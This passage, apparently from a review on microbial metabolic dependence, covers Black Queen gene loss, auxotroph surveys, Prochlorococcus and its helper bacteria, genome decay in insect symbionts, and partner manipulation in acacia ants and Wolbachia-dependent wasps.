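Here μₘ is the maximum growth rate, S is the nutrient concentration, and K is the concentration at which the cell grows at half its maximum rate. On ammonium, the maximum rate for *V. natriegens* is 0.43 per hour, but the helper keeps the concentration at only about 2 micromolar, and K is 10. The mutant therefore grows at 0.43 × 2/12, or about 0.07 per hour. On nitrogen gas the maximum is only 0.25 per hour, but the gas is abundant, with an S of 622 and a K of 100, so the ancestor grows at about 0.22. Schakel and colleagues added 30% to the mutant's growth rate because it no longer makes the enzyme, but it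 still grows at less than half the ancestor's rate.

They then simulated the whole community to find how large an advantage the mutant would need. At the measured rate of ammonium release, its maximum growth rate would have to be about eight times the ancestor's. A realistic figure is about 1.1 times, judging by how much *R. palustris* gains when it does not make the enzyme. A smaller advantage would be enough if the helper released 10 to 100 times as much ammonium, but the natural nitrogen fixers the researchers found data on release amounts within a factor of ten of the helper's.

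The difficulty is that the nitrogen-fixing enzyme works inside the cell, which uses most of the ammonium before it can escape. When Schakel and colleagues simulated a hypothetical enzyme that fixes nitrogen outside the cell, the mutant and the ancestor had equal access to the product. A 10% advantage was then enough for the mutant to spread from every starting frequency they tried. This may be why experiments with beta-lactamase, which does work outside the cell, produced the predicted result. Schakel and colleagues describe the same pattern in the few other known cases. Mutants that rely on neighbours to remove a poison seem to persist, whereas mutants that cannot make an amino acid tend to come and go.

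The mutant could still survive if it lived apart from its ancestor. The researchers put the mutant and the helper on one side of a vial of soft gel and the ancestor on the other. The mutant increased when rare, and the trend pointed to a stable mixture in which it made up about three-quarters of the *V. natriegens*. Even when the helper was on the ancestor's side, the mutant persisted at about 7%. In simulations, the mutant survived without a growth advantage by using up the glucose around it before the ancestor arrived.

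This route to dependence differs from the one in the Black Queen hypothesis. The mutant relies on a helper but gained nothing from losing the function, so it is not a beneficiary. A recently evolved strain of the alga *Chlamydomonas* may be similar. The original alga can use vitamin B12 but does not need it. According to *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities*, the new strain came to need the vitamin when a piece of mobile DNA landed in a single gene and disabled it. In *Exploring the onset of B12‐based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph*, Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022) found that bacteria could keep the new strain alive by supplying the vitamin, but that it grew more slowly with them than the independent alga did.

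### Turning a gene down instead of losing it

*Reciprocal cross-feeding between bacteria can limit the emergence of metabolic dependencies* (Chuang, Behringer and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment, in which *E. coli* and *R. palustris* grew together for more than two years. The *E. coli* fermented glucose and released organic acids that fed the *R. palustris*, which supplied ammonium in return. *R. palustris* also leaks enough adenine, a building block of DNA, to support *E. coli* that can't make its own. Since making adenine takes a lot of energy, the researchers expected the *E. coli* to lose the ability to make it.

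The researchers kept ten mixed cultures and ten cultures of each species alone, and once a week moved a small sample of each into fresh medium. The cultures went through 650 to 803 generations. The researchers then tested 40 *E. coli* isolates from the mixed cultures, each grown from a single cell. None needed adenine, and the researchers detected no new mutations in the genes for making it. A shortage of mutations cannot explain this, because the researchers counted 132 notable mutations in *E. coli* from the mixed cultures and only 31 in *E. coli* grown alone.

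The explanation appears to be that *E. coli* had already reduced the activity of the genes. Chuang and colleagues measured the activity of *purH*, a gene that *E. coli* needs to make adenine. In mixed cultures, its activity was 20% of the level in *E. coli* growing alone. Adding adenine to *E. coli* growing alone reduced it to 12%, so adenine itself was probably the signal. The researchers then deleted *purH* to test whether losing it helped. Given adenine, the mutant grew no faster than normal *E. coli*. It also didn't increase its share when the two competed in a mixed culture, although the results of that test were rather scattered.

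The same thing happened with iron. When *R. palustris* grew alone, mutations in its genes for making siderophores, molecules that bind iron, repeatedly spread. The mutants were probably using siderophores from their neighbours. In the mixed cultures these mutations did not spread, and a siderophore gene was only 20% as active. *R. palustris* may have been using siderophores from *E. coli*, whose siderophore gene was 3.3 times as active as when *E. coli* grew alone. In both cases, a partner's supply seems to have helped preserve genes that it could have made unnecessary.

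Most of the cost of a gene comes from using it, since the cell has to build the protein that the gene encodes. Suppose a cell turns a gene down to a fraction r of its normal activity, and its cost falls in proportion. Deleting the gene then saves only r × B, so a loss-of-function mutation spreads only if

r × B > C

With an r of 0.2, a saving of 0.2% shrinks to 0.04%. A mutant that cannot live alone would lose that saving if its supply fell just 0.04% below what it needs. The cell that kept the gene gets most of the saving without this risk, because it can turn the gene back up when the supply falls.

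Turning a gene down can remove the advantage of losing it, as it seems to have done for adenine, but the loss can still spread if the gene continues to burden the cell enough. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, the normal cells also turned down their amino-acid genes when they received amino acids, yet the auxotrophs still grew 7% faster, which the researchers attribute to the genes' remaining activity. The auxotrophs in D'Souza and Kost's experiment also had an advantage over cells that could regulate their genes.

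Regulation may protect an unused gene only for a time. While the supply lasts, a mutation that breaks the gene does little harm, so selection hardly acts against it, and such mutations can build up by chance. Eight hundred generations may be too few to see this. Regulatory genes can also mutate while the genes they control remain intact. Of the eight auxotrophs whose genomes D'Souza and Kost sequenced, only one had lost genes directly involved in making an amino acid. Mutations in regulatory genes were more common.

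Some losses only look like Black Queen losses. In an earlier set of mixed cultures with a different *E. coli* strain, a few cells did acquire mutations in their adenine genes. But adenine is toxic to that strain because of a fault in another gene. Chuang and colleagues found that either repairing the fault or deleting *purH* removed the toxicity. The mutations probably spread because they protected the cells from adenine rather than because they saved resources.

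Dependence did evolve in the *E. coli* that grew alone, for unknown reasons. Ten of 40 isolates could not grow without added nutrients, and adding adenine restored growth in only four of them. Chuang and colleagues suspect mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. D'Souza and Kost found mutations in another part of the same enzyme in both auxotrophs they sequenced from populations without amino acids. A change to this enzyme can alter the activity of many genes, so the dependence may be a side effect of a mutation that helped in some other way.

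### Dependence through gaining genes

The *E. coli* in Chuang and colleagues' mixed cultures adapted to the adenine their partner supplied, mainly by getting better at using it. A stretch of DNA that includes a gene for taking up adenine multiplied, reaching 40 copies in some cultures. Several isolates from these cultures grew better with adenine than without it, but they could still make their own. More of the uptake gene alone did not help, so any benefit from the extra copies may depend on neighbouring genes or on other mutations.

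Some dependences in nature may have started with a gain like this. A microbe that acquires a gene for feeding on a neighbour's waste can at first still live as it did before. It becomes dependent on the neighbour if it later loses its old way of feeding, or if competitors exclude it from its old food.

Hesse and O'Brien argue that the two routes have different consequences. A microbe that has lost a function still competes with its helper for the same food, and may win because it no longer uses resources to perform that function. A microbe that has gained the ability to eat its neighbour's waste competes with it less than before. If the waste was toxic, removing it also helps the neighbour, so both microbes can benefit.

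Rao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Horizontal gene transfer and gene loss drove the divergent evolution*, studied the Micrarchaeota, a group of very small single-celled organisms, some of which depend on a host. They attribute the group's differing degrees of dependence to both gene loss and the acquisition of genes from other organisms.

### How common is dependence in nature?

Estimates of the share of bacteria that can make all their amino acids differ widely. The figure was 24% in an earlier survey of 949 bacterial genomes, but Ramoneda, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomic and environmental distribution of bacterial amino acid auxotrophies*, examined 26,277 genomes and estimated 78.4%.

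Much of the disagreement is probably about how to interpret a missing gene. Surveys look for the genes of known pathways, so a gap may mean that the bacterium lacks the ability or, as is often the case, that it uses a gene nobody has identified. Ramoneda and colleagues cite a study of bacteria from ten genera that appeared to be auxotrophs but grew without any added amino acids. The researchers then found genes for nine of the 11 steps that had seemed to be missing.

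Ramoneda and colleagues therefore counted a pathway as lost only if at least 40% of its genes were missing. They tested this rule on 171 kinds of bacteria known to make every amino acid, and it wrongly counted a pathway as lost in 0.4% of cases. In known auxotrophs, it missed about 20% of the amino acids they could not make. It also cannot detect auxotrophs that kept the pathway's genes but have mutations elsewhere, as most of those in D'Souza and Kost's experiment did. The true share of bacteria that make all their amino acids may therefore be somewhat below 78.4%, but it is unlikely to be near 24%.

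The proportion of auxotrophs differs greatly between habitats. They are relatively rare in soil and water, and more common in fermented foods and in or on animals. *Amino acid auxotrophies in human gut bacteria* reports that in the gut of a typical healthy adult, about 54% of the bacteria probably cannot make tryptophan. This resembles the laboratory results, in which auxotrophs did best with a rich outside supply, but food alone is unlikely to support so many auxotrophs in the gut. The body absorbs most amino acids from food before they reach the large intestine, where most gut bacteria live. Neighbouring bacteria may supply much of what the auxotrophs need, though the source remains unknown.

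Ramoneda and colleagues found no significant relationship between the resources needed to make an amino acid and the share of auxotrophs that cannot make it. One might expect a positive relationship if bacteria lost these functions mainly to save resources. However, this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Bacteria make and leak less of the amino acids that need more resources, so both the saving and the supply may be smaller than the resources needed per molecule suggest.

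Experiments on bacteria from the wild can give much lower figures. *Low Levels of Amino Acid Auxotrophy Among Environmental Pseudomonas Isolates* describes tests on 315 strains of *Pseudomonas* from eight pond and eight soil communities. Only one strain, about 0.3% of the total, was an auxotroph, for histidine. Ramoneda and colleagues had predicted the same share from genomes for the family that includes *Pseudomonas*. The result supports their method, but it is weak evidence about other bacteria, because this family is among the most self-sufficient they examined.

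The tests also covered only bacteria that grow in the laboratory. Ramoneda and colleagues found more auxotrophs among genomes assembled from environmental samples, nearly all of which come from species that nobody has cultured. Dependence on amino acids may be one reason some species are hard to grow, but it is not the only one. *Accumulibacter*, a bacterium important in wastewater treatment, has never grown in pure culture, yet *Metagenomic characterization of the metabolism, evolution, and global distribution of Candidatus Accumulibacter* reports that about 60% of its strains can probably make all 20 amino acids.

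Amino acids are only one kind of dependence. Hesse and O'Brien cite figures indicating that 35 to 60% of species in the human gut cannot make particular B vitamins. Ramoneda and colleagues classed fewer than 1% of cyanobacteria as amino-acid auxotrophs, so a survey of amino acids would almost certainly count *Prochlorococcus* as self-sufficient, even though it needs neighbours to remove peroxide.

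Some biologists argue that microbes rarely help one another and mostly compete, while others reply that so many auxotrophs could not exist without help. *Spatial structure*, a review from 2026, describes both positions. The two are compatible, because a microbe can need an amino acid from its neighbour and still harm that neighbour by taking its sugar. An experiment that measures only whether two species grow better or worse together would detect the competition but not the dependence. Testing what each species needs is slow. Ramoneda and colleagues had 26,277 genomes but could find only 19 kinds of bacteria with both a sequenced genome and experimentally established amino-acid requirements.

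## What happens when the helper fails, and can the function be regained?

A beneficiary can lose its supply even while its helper thrives. The helper performs the function for its own benefit, so when it needs the function less, its neighbours get less too. Recovery depends mainly on how much of the function the beneficiary's genome still encodes and whether it can take up genes from other microbes. *Prochlorococcus* partly compensated for its loss within about 500 generations in the laboratory. Bacteria that live inside insects usually lose functions permanently, and the insects may suffer unless they acquire a different partner.

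### A healthy helper that stopped helping

Hennon, Morris and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of elevated CO2 on Prochlorococcus and microbial interactions*, grew *Prochlorococcus* and *Alteromonas* together at 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide, close to the present level in air, and at 800, a level projected for 2100. At 800, *Prochlorococcus* took longer to start growing after each move to fresh medium, and more of its cells seemed to die. The catalase gene in *Alteromonas* was less active, and the cultures removed hydrogen peroxide about six times more slowly.

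*Alteromonas* may have needed less catalase. When carbon dioxide is scarce, photosynthetic cells sometimes capture oxygen instead and then release by-products such as glycolate. With more carbon dioxide, they should release less. Barreto Filho, Lu and colleagues (2022) link this reduction to a lower level of peroxide inside *Alteromonas* in *Community context and pCO2 impact the transcriptome of the "helper" bacterium Alteromonas*. They offer this as a possible explanation, based largely on which genes were active.

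In the 2012 equations, such a change lowers k for each helper cell but doesn't change N, the number of helpers, so counting the *Alteromonas* in the water would not reveal it.

Other microbes in the sea also remove peroxide, including the rivals that Calfee and colleagues tested, so the failure of one helper should do less harm there than in a test tube. But a second supplier is little use if the same change weakens both. Barreto Filho and colleagues grew two strains of *Synechococcus* with *Alteromonas* at 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide. One strain was unaffected. The other's overall growth was about 17% slower because it started growing two days later and lost more cells after each transfer, although it grew about 11% faster once growth began. They did not test whether this strain also removed less peroxide.

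### Five hundred generations together

Hennon and colleagues' experiment was too short for much evolution. Lu, Entwistle and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer one, described in *Coevolution of marine phytoplankton and Alteromonas bacteria in response to pCO2*. They paired six clones of *Prochlorococcus* with six clones of *Alteromonas*, and split each pair into two lines, one at 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide and one at 800. Whenever the *Prochlorococcus* reached a set density, they moved a twenty-sixth of the culture into fresh medium. Most lines went through about 500 generations. Other lines paired *Alteromonas* with *Synechococcus* or with one of two larger algae.

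The researchers then revived the frozen ancestors and tested old and new strains in different combinations. They counted a culture as dead if it showed no sustained growth within four weeks.

*Prochlorococcus* had become less dependent on *Alteromonas*. The evolved strains still died more often without it, but the difference was smaller than for their ancestor. The ancestor also grew more slowly at 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 400, but the lines that had evolved at 800 no longer showed this slowdown.

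None of this seems to have required catalase. All 12 lines had mutations in the promoter of the gene for plastoquinol terminal oxidase, and most had them in the promoter of the gene for thioredoxin reductase. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that controls how active a gene is. Both enzymes help protect cyanobacteria from peroxide and similar chemicals, so *Prochlorococcus* had probably evolved a partial substitute for catalase using genes it still had.

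The evolved *Alteromonas* helped *Prochlorococcus* less than its ancestor had. When the researchers paired ancestral *Prochlorococcus* with *Alteromonas* from the evolved cultures, more cultures died than with ancestral *Alteromonas*. Ancestral *Alteromonas* also made *Prochlorococcus* grow faster than it did alone, but the evolved strains did not, and those that had evolved with the larger algae slowed *Prochlorococcus* growth. Lu and colleagues later found that the evolved strains' secretions had lost two enzyme activities, though nobody has shown that this is why the strains help less.

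The researchers had thought that *Alteromonas*, which depended on *Prochlorococcus* for carbon, might instead evolve to restore its help at 800 parts per million. They now suspect that competition prevented this, since other experiments suggest that *Alteromonas* competes with its photosynthetic partners for nitrogen. This weakens the earlier argument that *Prochlorococcus* does its helper no harm, which may hold in the open sea but not in a tube where both need the same nitrogen.

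We can't tell from the experiment which change came first. *Prochlorococcus* may have evolved stronger defences because its helper got worse, or the defences may have been useful in the cultures from the start. A comparison with *Prochlorococcus* that evolved alone would help, but in preliminary trials the researchers could not keep it alive alone for more than a few transfers.

It is also unclear why wild *Prochlorococcus* lacks these defences if a few mutations can produce them. One possible reason is that help is steadier in the sea than in a tube with a single helper.

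### From a quiet gene to a missing pathway

A lost function is easiest to regain when the cell has only turned the gene down, because it can turn the gene up again without a mutation. *Alteromonas* could presumably do this with its catalase gene, but only in response to its own need for the enzyme, so *Prochlorococcus* may die nearby without triggering the increase.

A broken gene is harder to restore. If one letter of its DNA has changed, a second mutation has to change it back or make up for it elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that the right mutation happens once in ten billion cell divisions. In a culture of a million cells, it would take about 10,000 generations to appear. Among the 10²⁵ *Prochlorococcus* in the sea, it would happen a million billion times per generation. If two letters had to change back, and neither change helped alone, the chance would fall to one in 10²⁰ per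 division. This would almost never happen in the culture, but it would still happen about 100,000 times per generation in the sea.

A gene therefore becomes harder to repair the longer it goes unused, because further mutations damage it. A gene that is useful only now and then can decay in the same way. Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, describe a simple model of this. Let s be the advantage of having the working gene, and μ the chance per generation that a mutation breaks it. (In the previous sections μ stood for growth rate.) In a large population, the share of cells with a working gene settles at

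1 − μ/s

if s is greater than μ, and at zero if it is not. Suppose that mutations break the gene once in a million generations. If having it gives an average advantage of one in 100,000, then 90% of cells keep it. If the advantage is only one in two million, the gene disappears, even though losing it saves nothing. Some strains of *Prochlorococcus* have lost genes for repairing DNA, which would raise μ and put more of their other genes at risk.

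Once a gene is completely lost, mutations in the remaining DNA are unlikely to recreate it, so the cell has to get a copy from elsewhere. Bacteria can absorb loose DNA from their surroundings, receive DNA directly from another cell, or acquire it from a virus that picked it up in a previous host. A free-living beneficiary often has a source nearby, since the helpers around it usually carry the gene it lacks. *Prochlorococcus* could probably regain *katG* this way if the gene were beneficial.

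It is hardest to regain a whole pathway, a series of reactions that each need their own enzyme. One gene from the series may be useless without the others, so selection will not preserve it while the cell waits for the rest. (Bacteria often keep the genes of a pathway side by side, in which case a single transfer can deliver several at once.)

Partners can even lose different parts of one pathway. Mori, Ponce-de-León and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic Complementation in Bacterial Communities*, describe how two species of bacteria living in the aphid *Cinara cedri* together make the amino acid tryptophan. One carries out the first part of the process and the other finishes it. The aphid needs both because neither can make tryptophan alone.

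### Bacteria that cannot get genes back

The *Cinara* bacteria are symbionts, organisms that live in close association with another species. They live inside the aphid's cells. Most aphids have only one essential symbiont, *Buchnera*, which makes the amino acids missing from the plant sap that aphids eat. Mothers pass *Buchnera* to their young. Its ancestors moved into an aphid about 150 million years ago, and it now lives in almost all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species.

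A bacterium living inside a host has few ways to regain a lost function. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, explain that the size of a symbiont's population depends largely on the number of hosts, which is far smaller than the number of free-living bacteria. Genetic drift is therefore strong, and mildly harmful mutations can spread by chance. *Buchnera* also does not exchange DNA with other bacteria, so it has no source of replacement genes.

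Together these conditions produce what biologists call Muller's ratchet. Suppose an aphid population carries 1,000 lineages of *Buchnera*, and only ten of them have no harmful mutations. If the aphids that house those ten happen to leave no daughters, the best remaining lineages have one harmful mutation each. Bacteria that exchange DNA could combine the sound parts of two damaged genomes into an undamaged one. *Buchnera* can't, so the whole population stays worse off unless a rare mutation reverses the damage. The same accident can then remove the lineages with one harmful mutation, and so on.

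When researchers first sequenced *Buchnera*'s genome, they found extensive gene loss and no new genes. Its remaining proteins are less stable than those of its free-living relatives, especially in heat. To compensate, it constantly makes a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape, at levels that *E. coli* reaches only under extreme heat. The genomes of some other insect symbionts have shrunk much further. Martínez-Cano and colleagues put the smallest at about 140 genes, compared with about 1,300 for most of the smallest free-living microbes that grow in the laboratory.

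Unlike Black Queen loss, this decay can remove genes that would benefit both the symbiont and its host. Selection may still contribute, and Martínez-Cano and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that it does so soon after a bacterium moves into a host.

*Sodalis glossinidius*, which lives in tsetse flies, seems to be at this early stage. Its genome is still about as large as a free-living bacterium's, but 49% of its genes are broken, compared with about 1% in free-living bacteria. Unlike *Buchnera*, it can also grow outside its host, and Pescod, Haines and colleagues used this ability to watch the decay continue (*Laboratory evolution drives continued genome degradation in the facultative tsetse symbiont*, 2026). In 2007 they took one strain from each of two flies in the same laboratory colony. They froze one, and from 2009 they moved the other to fresh medium every 10 to 14 days for ten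 years.

The strain in culture had lost a stretch of DNA, containing 31 genes, that the frozen strain still had. Eighteen of those genes were already broken, which fits the usual account that small mutations disable genes and larger deletions later remove them. But the stretch also included *thiM*, a working gene involved in making vitamin B1. Elsewhere, 12 small insertions had shifted a gene's reading frame, so its protein came out wrong.

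This is weak evidence about how fast genes disappear, because it comes from a single line of bacteria. The frozen strain is also a relative of that line and not its ancestor, so some of the differences may date from before 2007.

The symbiont *Verminephrobacter* has an ancient partnership with earthworms, which pass it to their offspring as aphids do with *Buchnera*. But offspring receive it from both parents, so different lineages can meet, and it still takes up foreign DNA. Its genome has not shrunk. Bennett and Moran conclude that the ratchet-like decay need not occur when a symbiont can still acquire DNA. One case can't separate the effect of new genes from other peculiarities of earthworms, but it suggests that even a very old partnership need not lead to genome decay.

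### Hosts bound to a failing partner

Aphids now need *Buchnera* for more than food. Without it they produce few or no young, even on a diet with enough nutrients. Bennett and Moran argue that while *Buchnera* was always present, aphids accumulated mutations that would be harmful only without it. Supplying the amino acids from outside is therefore no longer enough to replace *Buchnera*, although a simple auxotroph needs only the nutrient it can't make. An insect can come to need even a harmful microbe in this way, if the microbe is always present.

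The host also has to make up for its symbiont's decay. Mealybugs and psyllids, two other groups of sap-feeding insects, carry genes for building the outer layers of a bacterial cell, which their symbionts can no longer build alone. These genes keep the symbionts working but make the symbionts' own versions unnecessary, so the symbionts can lose still more genes. Bennett and Moran call this spiral a "rabbit hole" that hosts rarely escape.

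Hosts are also vulnerable to whatever harms their symbionts. Heat that an insect could survive can kill the bacteria it depends on. Carpenter ants are limited by the heat sensitivity of their symbiont *Blochmannia*. *Extended genomes*, an article on symbiosis and evolution, suggests that *Buchnera* may limit where aphids can live for the same reason. It adds that a symbiont may decay over several million years and eventually stop being viable.

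### Changing partners

A few insects may have left such partnerships. Some leafhoppers appear to have lost their symbionts when they switched from sap to the contents of leaf cells. More often, the host acquires a second symbiont, which takes over what the first does badly and sometimes replaces the first entirely. According to *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of insect symbioses, yeasts have replaced *Buchnera* in some aphids. The review also notes that new partners often come from groups of bacteria that infect other sap-feeding insects as pathogens or nonessential symbionts.

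Some insects have changed partners repeatedly. *Dynamic Acquisition and Loss of Dual-Obligate Symbionts in the Plant-Sap-Feeding Adelgidae* reconstructs the history of the adelgids, small conifer-feeding relatives of aphids. In the branch that feeds on larch, a new symbiont probably replaced the original, a second newcomer joined it, the first newcomer then disappeared, and a third joined the second.

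To replace an old symbiont inside an insect's cells, a new one must survive in the host, pass reliably to the young, displace the old symbiont, and benefit the host by taking over the old one's work. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the first three in a grain beetle. The beetle's native symbiont supplies an ingredient for tyrosine, an amino acid that beetles need to harden and darken their shells. The researchers injected females with about 6,000 cells of *Sodalis praecaptivus*, a relative of the tsetse symbiont that also grows in culture.

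Within a week the newcomer had multiplied into the millions. It invaded the organs where the native symbiont lived, and about 94% of its transmissions to the young succeeded. The native symbiont's cells became swollen and misshapen, but its gene activity barely changed. In the third generation of offspring, all six infected beetles that the researchers examined had lost the native symbiont.

The fourth step did not happen. Almost none of the injected beetles lived for 80 days, compared with 80% of the uninfected ones, and they had far fewer young. Their offspring were also paler, which suggests a shortage of tyrosine. The new microbe had displaced the old one without supplying what it had supplied. Krüsemer and colleagues think this may be the start of a replacement, since a microbe that passes from mother to young benefits when its host does well, and may evolve to do less harm. The experiment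 covered only three generations, which is too few to test this.

The same species of *Sodalis* has done better in a grain weevil. Krüsemer and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers engineered the bacterium to release extra tyrosine, then used it to replace the weevil's own symbiont. It could therefore supply tyrosine from the start.

In nature, a new symbiont often seems to settle beside the old one before replacing it. Bennett and Moran note that in cicadas, spittlebugs and their relatives, new symbionts usually live in a different type of cell from the ones they replaced. This suggests that the two lived together for a time, so the host didn't have to survive a gap in its supply. But one symbiont or the other soon loses the abilities they share, and the host can end up needing both, as *Cinara cedri* does. The new symbiont also begins to decay. Replacement is rare compared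 with the rate at which new insect species form, and it delays the failure of the host's supply but leaves the host dependent.

Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, are an example of a more lasting solution. They descend from bacteria that moved into another cell, yet they have not become a similar burden. According to Bennett and Moran, this is likely because most of the genes that control mitochondrial reproduction have moved into the host's genome, and because egg-producing cells in animals remove mitochondria with harmful mutations.

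### When rare failures outweigh a steady saving

The 2012 equations leave out rare failures of supply. An example with invented numbers shows how much these failures can matter. Suppose a loss-of-function mutation lets a lineage increase by 0.2% relative to self-sufficient cells each generation. Occasionally the supply fails, killing 99% of the mutants and none of the self-sufficient cells.

Over n generations, the mutants' numbers relative to the others grow by a factor of about e^(0.002n), where e is about 2.718. Each failure then divides them by 100. The two effects cancel when

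0.002 × n = ln 100 ≈ 4.6

so n is 4.6 / 0.002, or about 2,300 generations. The loss pays in the long run only if failures are rarer than that. With a failure every 3,000 generations, the mutants multiply about 400-fold between failures and end each cycle four times as common relative to the others. With a failure every 1,000 generations, they multiply only about sevenfold, and end each cycle at 7% of where they began. (A cell that grows 0.2% faster, as in the estimate for *katG*, gains only about 0.14% per doubling. The break-even point would then be about 3,300 generations.)

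Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage that has shrunk to a hundredth of its size has to grow a hundredfold to recover. At 0.2% per generation, this takes about 2,300 generations. A 0.2% gain therefore can't make up for a 99% loss once in 1,000 generations, even though that loss averages only about 0.1% per generation.

Selection can still favour the loss almost all the time, because a future failure has no effect on which cells grow fastest now. Suppose that failures come every 2,000 generations, slightly too often for the loss to be an advantage overall, and that mutants make up 10% of the population just after a failure. By the next failure they make up 86%. That failure kills about 85% of the whole population and leaves the mutants at just under 6% of the survivors. The mutants' share falls slowly from one failure to the next, yet most of the population depends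 on the supply when it fails.

Failures at irregular intervals are even more dangerous. During an unusually long gap between failures, the mutants may replace the self-sufficient cells entirely. The loss then persists even if failures later become frequent, because no remaining cell can do without the supply.

The break-even point also depends on whether mutants survive somewhere. If a failure kills every mutant everywhere, losing the function has no lasting benefit, however rarely failures occur. If failures strike different places at different times, mutants from unaffected places can recolonise the rest. With many places and enough movement between them, the simple average is nearly right, and losing the function can be beneficial even if each place suffers a failure about once in 500 generations.

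Some insect symbionts lose functions in good times, and the loss can harm their hosts later. In pea aphids that live in constantly cool conditions, a mutation can spread that disables part of the heat response of their symbiont, *Buchnera*, and leaves the aphids more vulnerable to a hot spell. Some other aphids feed inside galls, swellings on a plant where the sap is probably richer, and their *Buchnera* has lost the ability to make certain nutrients. Bennett and Moran suggest that this loss could prevent the aphids from returning to ordinary sap, and that similar losses may have driven some insects extinct. Such extinctions would be hard to detect, because the surviving species are the ones whose supply has not yet failed. But most of these partnerships are millions of years old, so new species in these groups must generally have formed faster than old ones died out.

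## When can a supplier exploit an organism that depends on it?

A supplier can exploit an organism that depends on it if it can give less or take more without harming itself, and if the organism has no better alternative. Most microbial helpers can't do this, because the benefit leaks out of them whether or not they get anything back. Suppliers that control delivery have more power, and some also make it harmful to leave. But a supplier that needs its partner or has rivals can exploit it only to a limited extent.

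### A leak gives no leverage

*Alteromonas* could withhold its help from *Prochlorococcus* only by leaving the peroxide in the water, which would damage *Alteromonas* too. It also could not protect some neighbours and not others, since they all live in the same water. Because microbes do not make threats, a supplier has leverage here if lineages that adjust their supply to what they get in return leave more descendants than lineages that do not. A helper whose product escapes cannot adjust its supply this way.

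Gude, Pherribo and Taga (2020) argue in *Emergence of Metabolite Provisioning as a By-Product of Evolved Biological Functions* that cells also release amino acids and vitamins as a side effect, although these look easier to withhold because cells make and use them internally. A cell burst by a virus feeds its neighbours only briefly, but many viruses attacking many kinds of microbes at different times could keep up a fairly steady supply.

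Living cells may also release a surplus. A cell makes several amino acids from the same ingredients, so it cannot easily match the output of each one to its needs. Its output also fluctuates by chance, because it has only a few copies of some proteins. Running short of one amino acid slows growth, so a cell may benefit from making slightly too much and pumping out the excess. If it stopped pumping, the excess could poison it. Such pumps exist, but the idea that cells use them this way during normal growth is still a conjecture.

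Many species supply these functions to many others, so a helper has no particular partner to reward or penalise. The beneficiary is more likely to exploit the helper than the reverse. Hesse and O'Brien suggest that whether it does depends on who gets most of the benefit. In compost polluted with copper, one species released compounds that made the copper less harmful, which helped a copper-sensitive species grow better. But the compounds did not fully restore the sensitive species' growth, and it did not exploit the producer.

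### Benefit received and harm of leaving

The benefit received is how much better an organism does with its supplier than its ancestor did without one. It is easy to confuse with the harm of leaving, which is how much worse the organism would do if it lost the supplier now.

Suppose a self-sufficient cell leaves 100 descendants, while a mutant that has lost *katG* leaves 100.2 with helpers nearby and none without them. The mutant gains only 0.2 descendants over the self-sufficient cell, but it would lose all 100.2 without its helpers. An experiment that removes the supplier measures only that loss, so even a large effect is no evidence that the partnership provided much benefit.

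In this example, leaving the helpers was harmful because the organism had lost a function that it was better off without while they supplied it. The helpers did nothing to make leaving harmful, but in some other partnerships the supplier seems to cause the harm.

### Ants that can digest only their host's nectar

Some acacia trees in Mexico and Central America house ants in hollow thorns. According to *Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants*, the trees secrete nectar for the workers and grow small bodies rich in protein and fat for the larvae. The ants, which never nest anywhere else, patrol the tree and sting animals that try to eat it.

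Most of the sweet foods that ants eat contain sucrose, which they split into simpler sugars with an enzyme called invertase. As Yong (2013) recounts in *Trees Trap Ants Into Sweet Servitude*, the ecologist Martin Heil found in 2005 that adult workers of one acacia ant, *Pseudomyrmex ferrugineus*, have no invertase activity. The tree secretes invertase into its nectar, so the sucrose is already split when the ants drink it. In 2008 Heil found that the larvae have working invertase, which stops working only when they become adults. This counts against a Black Queen loss, in which the ants would have dropped an enzyme that their host supplied.

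Heil and colleagues identified the cause in *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014). One of the main proteins in the nectar is another enzyme, chitinase, and it blocked the invertase in fluid from the ants' guts. It did so quickly and without any living cells present, so the one enzyme probably acts directly on the other. The dependence then develops in four steps:

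1. A worker emerges from her pupa with working invertase.
2. Her first meal is acacia nectar, which contains chitinase.
3. The chitinase disables her invertase.
4. She can no longer digest sucrose, so she goes on feeding on the nectar.

Heil compares the tree to a dairy whose lactose-free milk leaves its customers unable to digest any other milk.

The mechanism remains puzzling, since biochemists told Heil that they knew of no way for one of these enzymes to block the other. The evolutionary biologist Corrie Moreau asked why larvae and new adults do not turn to other foods while their invertase still works. Heil answers that nectar is almost always a worker's first adult meal, because it is the closest food or because her nestmates feed it to her. One dose is enough to block her invertase, and Yong describes the effect as irreversible.

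The ants do benefit from the tree, which feeds and houses them. But the nectar would presumably feed them just as well without the chitinase, which only makes it harmful for them to leave. The chitinase also ties the ants' food to the health of their tree, so they gain by defending it. This may make the partnership more reliable without harming the ants much, since they do not nest elsewhere anyway. Because the ants can still make invertase, the nectar has to disable the enzyme in every new worker.

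### Wasps that cannot make eggs without bacteria

*Asobara tabida* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fruit-fly larvae. Its cells contain *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live in many insects and pass from mother to offspring in the egg. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, a 2001 study, found *Wolbachia* in every wasp tested from 13 populations. When the researchers removed the bacteria with antibiotics, the females produced no mature eggs. The antibiotic itself probably did not cause this, because it did not affect egg production in a related wasp that carries no *Wolbachia*. The treated females were otherwise normal, and treated males were fertile.

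Each wasp carries three strains of *Wolbachia*. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis* (2004), Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues used low doses of antibiotic to remove some strains, and bred lines of wasps with different combinations. Females with only the strain wAtab3 produced about 255 eggs each, as many as females with all three. When the researchers removed every strain, none of the 78 females they examined produced eggs.

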